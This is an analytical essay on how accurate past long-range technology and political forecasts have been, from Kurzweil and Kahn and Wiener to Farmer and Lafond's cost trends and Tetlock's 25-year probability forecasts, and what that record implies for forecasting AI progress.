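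*Assessing Kurzweil* used nine volunteers to rate 172 statements about 2009, giving each volunteer the statements in a different random order. The raters disagreed considerably. Armstrong was the most generous, while volunteers from a group called Youtopia judged 30% of the statements at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim more than 50% accuracy. The results for 2019 were much worse, with 52% of ratings "false", and "false" and "weakly false" ratings together outnumbering true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky rated the whole record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with notable hits.

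Luu objects that the 2019 percentages pool everyone's ratings. Volunteers chose which statements to rate, so statements with more ratings count for more, and the percentages don't reliably show how many predictions came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", whereas 12% of all ratings were "true".

The criticism of the method is sound, but 3% is a poor estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy. An average reaches either end of the scale only if nearly all the raters agree, so one dissenter can move a statement into the middle. Averaging put 32 statements, or 30%, at the "false" end, compared with 52% of individual ratings. It removed most of the hits and a large share of the misses, leaving two-thirds of the statements in between. By both methods, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were wrong much more often than right.

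Luu scored the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited for the 86% figure, and found 4 of 59 right, or 7%. Some readers defend Kurzweil by arguing that his claims were so bold that even a low hit rate is informative. Luu answers that the correct predictions weren't the bold ones. Kurzweil was right that the economy would not collapse and that many people would have cochlear implants, but wrong that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

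### Who did well, according to Luu

Of the other futurists on Wikipedia's list, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the rest made predictions that were too vague to score or were about dates still to come. Luu thinks these people failed in similar ways. They applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to every subject, knew each subject only superficially, and rarely reviewed their mistakes. Dixon, for instance, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them.

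Luu had to rely on memory to find people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon in 2004, made nine predictions about computing, mostly five to ten years ahead, and scored 50%. Memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s gave no dates, but Luu found their picture of how the internet would develop uncannily accurate. These people all had deep knowledge of the field and access to good information about it. Luu concedes that choosing them from memory invites survivorship bias, and notes that Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, was as well informed as Gates had been but dismissed the iPhone.

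So deep knowledge was associated with accuracy in this small sample but did not guarantee it. The forecasts also covered much shorter periods than those of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The finding would suggest that AI researchers can forecast AI better than general futurists, at least for the next decade, but it fits poorly with the low scores of the expert panel in Mullins's data.

### Does more work make a better forecast?

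Luu's objection to the rest of Karnofsky's argument does not depend on how Asimov's predictions are scored. Good forecasters state probabilities because they have studied a subject closely enough to know how unsure they are. Luu thinks that reports on AI timelines, including the one that compares AI with biological brains, extend a few trends that their writers do not know in depth, much as the old futurists did, and then add probabilities. On this view, calibration training and long reports make a forecast look careful without improving it.

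In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth guessed that the AI reports would do somewhat worse than the three writers, because their authors want to look respectable as well as be accurate. Wentworth suggested consultancies and think tanks as a better comparison. Arb's data collector replied that the writers' own bias, toward being entertaining, was much larger.

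The studies in the previous section come closest to the comparison Wentworth wanted. The 35% in Mullins's data falls within the novelists' recounted range of 28% to 40%. But Mullins's forecasters faced a harder test because they also had to get the date roughly right, whereas most of Arb's predictions had no dates. The comparison therefore cannot show whether professional effort helped. Karnofsky's claim that it should help is a reasonable guess without direct evidence.

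Another reader doubted that any of this bears on AI, because machines that do science better and faster than people would be a much bigger change than a telephone with a screen. Arb's difficulty grades provide limited evidence on this. On difficult predictions, Clarke was right 14 times and wrong 10 times, and Asimov was right 10 times and wrong 11 times, so boldness alone did not ruin their accuracy. But most of those hits were single inventions or habits, and none was a transformation of the whole economy.

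### What counts as "fine"

Part of the dispute is therefore about scoring. Counting near misses as misses lowers the rates by a few points, and excluding vague hits would lower them further, though nobody has measured by how much. The two sides would probably disagree even if they accepted the same numbers, because they use the record to answer different questions. Karnofsky set out to test the claim that thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and a writer who is right a third of the time on non-obvious questions is some evidence against that. Luu wants to know whose methods to rely on, and a method that is wrong most of the time is not reliable, however interesting its hits. Karnofsky counts Asimov's 44% as a good result. Luu counts Yegge's 50% as good because the scoring was strict and Yegge's reasons held up as well as the predictions.

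Neither essay compares the hit rates with how well an ordinary informed person of 1964 would have done on the same list. A reader of Karnofsky's essay proposed checking what sceptics said when the predictions came out, and whether they were right for the right reasons. That would be slow, but it would separate foresight from safe guesses better than grades assigned in 2022 do.

Neither Karnofsky nor Arb appears to have published a reply to Luu. Luu thanks Leech and Yagudin among those who sent comments, corrections or discussion, and credits Arb with checking its raters' work and paying for errors that were found, which Armstrong's studies did not do. According to a note in Arb's file, Karnofsky will revise his essay if the corrections together change its overall conclusion.

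## Computing or physical technology: which record applies to AI

The hit rates for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein combine forecasts about spaceships, farms and telephones. Forecasts about computing have done much better than forecasts about almost anything else, so what these hit rates imply for AI depends on which technologies AI most resembles.

The best evidence comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds grade each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 5 meant the grader wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.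 About 45% of the forecasts passed, with an average grade of 2 or better. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field, including aerospace, defense, materials and health, did better than about 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

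Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time. Falling costs let more people experiment with the technology, which kept the improvement going, so a forecaster who assumed the trend would continue was usually right. Albright advises forecasters to look for such trends.

That explanation came after the results. With a hundred forecasts in nine fields, the average field has only about eleven, so one field could have come top by chance. Some of the computing forecasts may also have been easy, since large firms were already buying computers in 1967. A harder problem is that other fields had trends too. The economist John Kay notes that anyone who had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and that only in electronics would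 the projection have been too low. A trend visible in 1967 was therefore a good guide only if it lasted, which forecasters could not check at the time.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser also concludes that Kahn and Wiener were "hugely overconfident". He cites their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities of up to 83%, so those for the main list should have been higher than 83%. Muehlhauser allows for a milder reading of their words, and *The Year 2000* disclaims any attempt to predict particular events.

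If the forecasters gave every item a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than an uninformed guess. On the computing items alone, the same confidence would have scored about 0.17. That confidence was nearly right for computing but much too high for most of the rest, so it matters a great deal whether AI resembles computing or the other technologies.

### How quickly errors grow

Albright's evidence is a single list. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested trends directly on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer.

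They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size *K*. The shocks do not fade, so a bad year leaves every later cost higher than it would have been. To forecast, they take the average change over the past *m* years and continue it for another *τ* years. In the simple version of the model, the variance of the error is

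*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds *K*². The second comes from estimating the drift from only *m* noisy years. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and any error in it recurs in each of the *τ* years.

For solar modules, *K* = 0.15. With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × 40 = 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.95. Because these are logarithms, an error of one standard deviation means the real cost could be the forecast multiplied or divided by about 2.6. At the historical rate of decline, costs would fall by a factor of about 7.4 over the 20 years of the forecast, so the forecast is useful but rough.

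Farmer and Lafond tested whether errors grow like this by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past date, using only the data before it. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as big because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the factor of 2.6 to about 3.6.

The table applies the simple formula to five of their technologies, again with 20 years of data and a 20-year forecast. The last column shows the error divided by the yearly drift, which is how many years early or late a given cost level might arrive.

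| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly noise *K* | One standard deviation in cost | The same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 4.6 | 3 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 11 | 5 |
| US cars | 8% | 0.05 | factor of 1.4 | 4 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 2.6 | 9 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | factor of 1.7 | 25 |

Computing has improved far more than physical technologies such as cars, but its progress has not been unusually regular. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, and the forecast cost of a memory chip is far less certain than that of a car. Over the 33 years of Kahn and Wiener's forecast, costs fall by a factor of roughly 15 million at the transistor's rate and 14 at the car's. With a change as large as the transistor's, an error of three or five years makes little difference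 to whether businesses everywhere have computers by 2000. This explanation fits Albright's result better than the idea that computing is easier to forecast in general.

The test also makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it would have been for a real forecaster. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. The paper's error estimates therefore describe technologies that kept improving, and are less useful for estimating the chance that a promising one will stop.

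### As far forward as the trend runs back

In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed the simpler rule that a trend may be extended as far forward as it already runs back. The formula gives this some support. Its two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*, so a forecaster who follows the rule stops at the point where errors in the slope start to outweigh future shocks.

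But errors grow gradually past that point. Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, four times further than the rule allows, and their model still predicted the size of the errors well. For solar modules 20 years ahead, the simple formula gives a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of 4.5 from five years of data, compared with 2.6 from 20 years. Forecasts that keep to the rule can also be unreliable, especially when the trend is short. Five years of solar data extended for five years imply a fall in cost of 39%, with a standard deviation almost as large as the predicted change.

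The rule of forecasting no further ahead than a technology's age has been wrong in both directions. The transistor was 20 years old in 1967, so the rule would have excluded computing forecasts beyond 1987. Kahn and Wiener forecast to 2000, and about 80% of their computing forecasts came true.

Solar power shows the opposite. Solar output grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that if that growth continued, the sun would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. That extends a 30-year trend by less than 14 years, well within the rule. But in 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity and perhaps 3% of its energy, so the forecast will miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does, and they gave the 20% figure without error estimates.

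The rule also does not account for the chance that a trend will end. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if you come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long as it already has. If that holds for trends, a forecaster who uses Kokotajlo's rule to its limit should expect the trend to break before the forecast date about half the time.

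### The case for computing

AI runs on chips, and its progress produces curves that look like those of computing. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a drift more than twice as fast as the transistor's.

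Extrapolating trends in AI performance has passed at least one small test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Someone who had extended that trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the relation between computing power and performance has stayed surprisingly consistent as computing power grew many times over. Some forecasters derive dates for human-level AI from the growth in computing power.

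If AI belongs with computing, Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how far to trust the METR curve. They found that yearly noise, *K*, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift, which gives about 0.92 for a seven-month doubling. Extending seven years of data for another seven, as Kokotajlo's rule allows, would then give a forecast with a standard deviation of a factor of about 30 in task length. At such a fast drift, that amounts to about three years early or late, or nearly four with the correction for runs of good and bad years. The calculation takes its noise estimate from the costs of other products and applies it to a drift faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's data, so it is only an illustration.

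It also assumes that the drift stays the same, but some expect it to fall and others expect it to rise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's data and forecast a plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough as large as the models that reason at length before answering. Progress has since sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast, set a little above the trend, that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, though the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours.

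METR's later study of the AI company Anthropic found something similar. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

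A change in a trend's pace makes Kokotajlo's rule hard to apply. If the trend began in 2019, a forecaster may extend it into the early 2030s. If a new and faster trend began in October 2025, the forecaster may extend it only to about the start of 2028. The faster trend, which gives the earliest dates, has the shortest history.

### The case for physical technology

Chips come from factories that take years to build, and they run in data centres that need land, cooling and electricity. Forecasts for big physical projects have a much worse record than those for computing. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They also mention a British reactor at Hinkley Point, which was due in 2023 and is still under construction. Past costs also give little reason to expect energy in general to become cheap.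 After inflation, coal cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890.

Denain and Ho (2026) argue that physical technology may matter even more after AI becomes very capable. Their essay, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In the usual story, they say, automating AI research quickly leads to AIs much better than human experts, and those AIs then develop nanotechnology or fast spacecraft within a few years. They find the first part quite plausible. The second part assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding technology back, and they say hardly anyone has checked this assumption. People have thought hard about how good AIs might become, but not about how difficult each invention would be.

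The computing record might be a poor guide to AI because experiments such as drug trials and materials tests take time, however clever the person who designed them. Any forecast of transformative AI depends partly on how long such experiments take. Slow adoption of what AI can already do could add a separate delay.

However, some physical technologies improve quickly. DNA sequencing, a laboratory process, had the fastest fall in cost in Farmer and Lafond's data, at about 57% a year. Solar modules and nuclear power both became available in the 1950s. By 2013 solar modules cost about 2,330 times less, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive.

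Forecasts of energy costs suggest that a better way to divide technologies is by modularity, the extent to which manufacturers make them as many small, similar units. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and checked them against costs in 2019. Trend models did better than experts, but nearly all forecasts by either method were too pessimistic about progress. The models' forecasts for 2030 show lower costs for more modular technologies.

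AI depends on both modular products, such as chips and servers made by the million, and large projects that builders adapt to each site, such as power stations and chip factories. Robots could belong to either group, since factories can make them in volume but each new kind of work may need its own engineering. So the computing record fits forecasts of the cost of running a model, and the poorer record of large projects fits forecasts of when there will be enough electricity to run very many models.

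### No agreed unit

AI may not fit either class, because there is no agreed unit for general ability. Farmer and Lafond say that finding a constant unit is a common problem in forecasting technology. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same today as it was in 1960, but television sets kept improving, which makes their prices hard to compare over time. General ability in AI is harder to measure than either.

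The time horizon is the best attempt so far, because it uses hours of human work. But human times are hard to measure. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. At a seven-month doubling, that moves a date by about eight months, which is small on the scale of decades. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and the data could not settle whether it did.

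The number's meaning matters more than its precision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the same update. Progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models were weaker on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

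Other measures disagree with one another in a similar way. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index by 166 to 164 but trails it on software by 164 to 167. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

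This evidence doesn't imply that AI progress is slow, only that a forecaster can extend a curve quite well and still not know which point on it corresponds to an AI that does everything human scientists do. Similarly, no one could tell from the transistor's cost curve which point corresponded to "pervasive business use of computers". Kahn and Wiener relied on judgement to forecast that and were mostly right, but their target was much less demanding.

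### Forecasts as plans

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that people who ask which class to use are mistaking plans for forecasts. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* distil what engineers, executives and investors have already said they intend to do, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts". In his view, engineers with enough resources can make the world match their plans, and companies have trillions of dollars to carry these out, so readers should not be impressed when some of the steps come true.

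The history of chips supports him. From the 1990s to 2016, the semiconductor industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers worked to those dates, and chip makers feared that their rivals would meet the dates first. Gordon Moore himself called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of the 80% that Albright found may therefore reflect the industry's spending to keep pace with Moore's forecast. The Army officers in Kott and Perconti's study had a similar advantage, because they were forecasting what the Army itself would build.

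A forecast that is really a plan is weaker evidence of foresight, but it is no less likely to come true. If anything, it is more likely to, because it has a budget behind it. It does, however, depend on the money continuing, so if investors lose patience, progress will slow. The chip roadmaps are a useful precedent here too, because they ended when the old pace became too difficult to keep.

Heavy funding doesn't always make a forecast come true. Missile defense received large budgets for decades, but "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based missile defense was among the four worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list. Recht's argument also applies only to the parts of a scenario that somebody wants. No company plans to lose control of its AI, so a forecast of loss of control needs other evidence.

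Recht also compares AI forecasts with the predictions of mass famine and overpopulation that Paul Ehrlich and others made around 1970, using exponential curves and later computer models. Ehrlich's famines did not happen when he predicted, and no one was paid to bring them about. If AI forecasts are like his, readers should expect them to fail. Recht's other complaint, that they are design documents, implies instead that a good share of them will succeed, at least while the funding lasts.

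### Choosing a class on better grounds

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think that debates about whether advanced AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, and only slightly disagreements about the technology. On that view, people choose the reference class that suits what they already believe. That fairly describes much of the debate, but the choice could rest partly on evidence.

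Researchers could choose which record applies to AI by features fixed in advance instead of by subject. For each of Albright's hundred forecasts, they could record whether a steady trend in the underlying technology was visible in 1967, how long it had run, and whether the product was modular. If those features predict success both in computing and in the other eight fields, researchers could use them and drop the label "computing". A claim about the cost of running an AI model would then go in one class and a claim about the supply of electricity in another.

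AI's own record could also provide an estimate of the noise, which the calculation above took from elsewhere. Someone could take a series such as METR's, forecast from every past date in it, and compare the errors with Farmer and Lafond's. There is little data for this so far. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of why that attempt had failed. Test makers had changed their scales and procedures, few records connected computing power to ability, and many of the results came from a handful of sources. Trend lines that agree may therefore be less independent than they look, though forecasters often find their agreement reassuring.

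For the physical half, Denain and Ho suggest picking one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. They know of one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor and found that it could double in size in weeks. They also cite older successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. They admit they chose examples that support their case. The method is better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will be built.

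Splitting a forecast in this way replaces one big choice of reference class with several smaller ones that are each easier to defend, but the most difficult choice remains. People did the work that improved the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, and none of those technologies took over any of it. If METR is right about where the recent speed-up came from, AI has started to take over some of the work of improving AI, and Farmer and Lafond's data contain no case like that.

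## Probability forecasts tested over decades

Few of the forecasts covered so far came with probabilities. Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for them from the start, then waited to see what happened. His first long-range questions date from 1988, and some of the forecasts have run for 25 years. These forecasts are the best available test of whether people who state probabilities can predict further ahead than people who describe the future in prose.

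### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published the main results of his study in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 forecasters commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and included journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Each answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it, on subjects such as elections, economic growth and wars. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a rise, a fall or little change in defence spending, and the forecaster gave a probability to each. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The blog post *the dismal performance* (ayjay, 2010) reposts an account that gives 82,361, probably because it counts each probability separately.

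The questions covered periods of 1 to 25 years, but when the book came out only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Its "long-term" results mostly concern forecasts of three to five years.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* showed that experts struggled to beat people from other fields and, on subjects such as changes of leader, a simple rule that extended past frequencies. Many people know the book for the claim that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but it did not show that, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

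The book also has a reputation for showing that foresight runs out after five years, partly because Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser agrees that accuracy fell on longer forecasts but found the drop smaller than he had assumed. According to the notes Open Philanthropy published with his review, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points on longer ones. They predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter forecasts and 13% on the longer ones.

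Accuracy fell so little partly because it was already low. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity and their reputations didn't depend on the results.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

The 2023 paper scores some of the longest-range forecasts, which Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked about things that change slowly but do sometimes change, to give forecasters a fair chance. In both years he asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between countries would move. Forecasters picked from eleven probabilities (0, 10%, 20% and so on) and spent about a minute on each country.

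Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts. The rest were well-educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Because Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both survey years, the answer was yes to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases.

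The uninformed guess of 50% is too easy to beat when most events don't happen, so Tetlock and his colleagues added two harder baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability equal to the observed frequency of the event, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Happened | Score for "no change" | Score for true base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
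|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists had half the error of a baseline set to the true frequency of change. On average they gave 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Across all three time horizons, the specialists made 66 nuclear forecasts above 50%, of which 15 were wrong.

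Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting borders. Both groups beat the baselines, but their lead over the true base rate shrank from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25.

Calibration was good on both subjects, with an average gap of 4 or 5 points between stated probabilities and what happened. This is less impressive than it sounds because 65% of all the answers were zero and most of the events did not occur.

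Nobody has scored prose visions and stated probabilities on the same questions, so any comparison is indirect. Assuming they were 90% sure of every item, Kahn and Wiener scored 0.45, the same as if they had said that none of the innovations would arrive. The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was less than half that of a "no change" forecast. These results favor stated probabilities, but the two sets of forecasts differ in subject and difficulty, and some prose scenarios about AI have done well.

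The nuclear result also rests on three countries and about 15 specialists. The paper's significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and distance as separate cases, though Pakistan alone accounts for six of them. The specialists' biggest error was on Iran, which they gave a 52% chance of building a bomb within 25 years. When Tetlock and his colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built one, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having built one, the lead shrank but remained.

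The paper concedes that the design favored the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". It covers only two subjects, but the study also contains 25-year forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions per person and of disasters such as famines and epidemics. According to the book, the last of the study's forecasts fell due by 2026. Scoring the emissions and disaster forecasts would help show whether the nuclear result was a fluke.

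### Why nuclear weapons were easier than borders

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A state needs certain equipment, materials and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. But borders move for many different reasons, and few people know the local politics of both Sri Lanka and Quebec.

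The 2023 paper suggests that four questions might reproduce much of the nuclear specialists' judgement: whether the state has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at risk, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

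A similar checklist for AI, covering chips, electricity, money and skilled researchers, would be most useful for forecasting which countries or companies will build systems like those that already exist. The 1997 forecasters only had to judge who would build nuclear weapons next, because people had known how to build them for half a century. Forecasting transformative AI is more like asking in the 1930s when somebody would build the first atomic bomb. No tournament has scored decade-long forecasts of a new technology. The 2022 tournament on existential risk collected long-range forecasts, but most of their target dates are still to come.

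### A catastrophe that did not happen

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last of these periods ends in 2097.

| Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | 10-year figure compounded, specialists | 10-year figure compounded, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
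| 50 | 29% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 75% |

The right-hand columns test whether the answers fit together. If the chance of an event in one period is *f* and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% risk each year therefore adds up to 63% over a century. The specialists' average answers come close to this formula. The generalists started with a much higher risk and raised it too slowly. This check is rough because it uses group averages, and a forecaster might reasonably expect the danger to fade. But Tetlock and his colleagues found the same tendency in the nuclear and border forecasts, where people who started at 10% or more usually raised their later figures too little.

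Readers can check in the same way whether the early and late figures in an AI timeline are consistent. But the chance of a breakthrough probably changes from year to year, so a mismatch with the formula is a reason to ask for an explanation and does not prove a mistake.

The specialists have the better score on nuclear war so far because they gave it a lower chance and it did not happen. If war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists, 0.85 to 0.73. Whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability will have the best record until it happens, so a good record before then is weak evidence of who is right. The same will be true of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

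For such events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a disaster strikes after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 10%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster does twice as badly.

### What forecasting sites show

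Websites where anyone can post a forecast hold far more data than Tetlock's long-range questions, but most of it comes from short-range forecasts. In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, and found that only 1,369 extended more than five years ahead.

Forecasts of more than five years had the best average Brier score, 0.140, compared with 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year. People chose different questions for different time ranges, so this does not mean that distant events are easier to foresee. When the blogger niplav compared predictions made at different times on the *same* question, the ones made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate.

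This also limits how much updating can improve a long-range forecast. A forecaster who revises a ten-year forecast every year will probably end up with a good one, mainly because by the last revision the outcome is only a year away. Those later revisions come too late for someone who must decide today whether to prepare for transformative AI.

Dillon's more useful finding is that predicted events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow the further ahead they forecast. Lines fitted to the results suggest that events given an 80% chance happened about 58% of the time when forecast more than five years ahead, compared with about 74% when forecast less than a year ahead. Dillon offered these lines only as a rough description of the errors. Most questions were about whether some particular thing would happen, and people may have found it hard to give a plausible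 story a low probability. Longer-range forecasts on Metaculus, a larger site, also tended to be too high.

Past forecasts about AI give mixed evidence on whether to discount a forecast of this kind, such as "transformative AI by 2036". An analysis by Open Philanthropy (2023) covers 69 Metaculus questions about AI, set between six months and more than six years ahead. Forecasters underestimated progress on tests of AI ability, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Accuracy did not change with how far ahead the questions looked, but the comparison was mainly between questions of under a year and questions of about two years.

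The data on superforecasters also cover only about a year. In the tournaments that identified them, they were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser notes that this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but one year of data is too little to tell.

### How fast foresight fades

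According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, a post on the EA Forum, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt find in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that short-term forecasting can be informative but is fragile when conditions change, which makes it hard to build a long forecast out of short ones. A forecast that depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has only a 33% chance of coming true. In practice the steps often share causes, so multiplying their probabilities can make the forecast seem less likely than it is.

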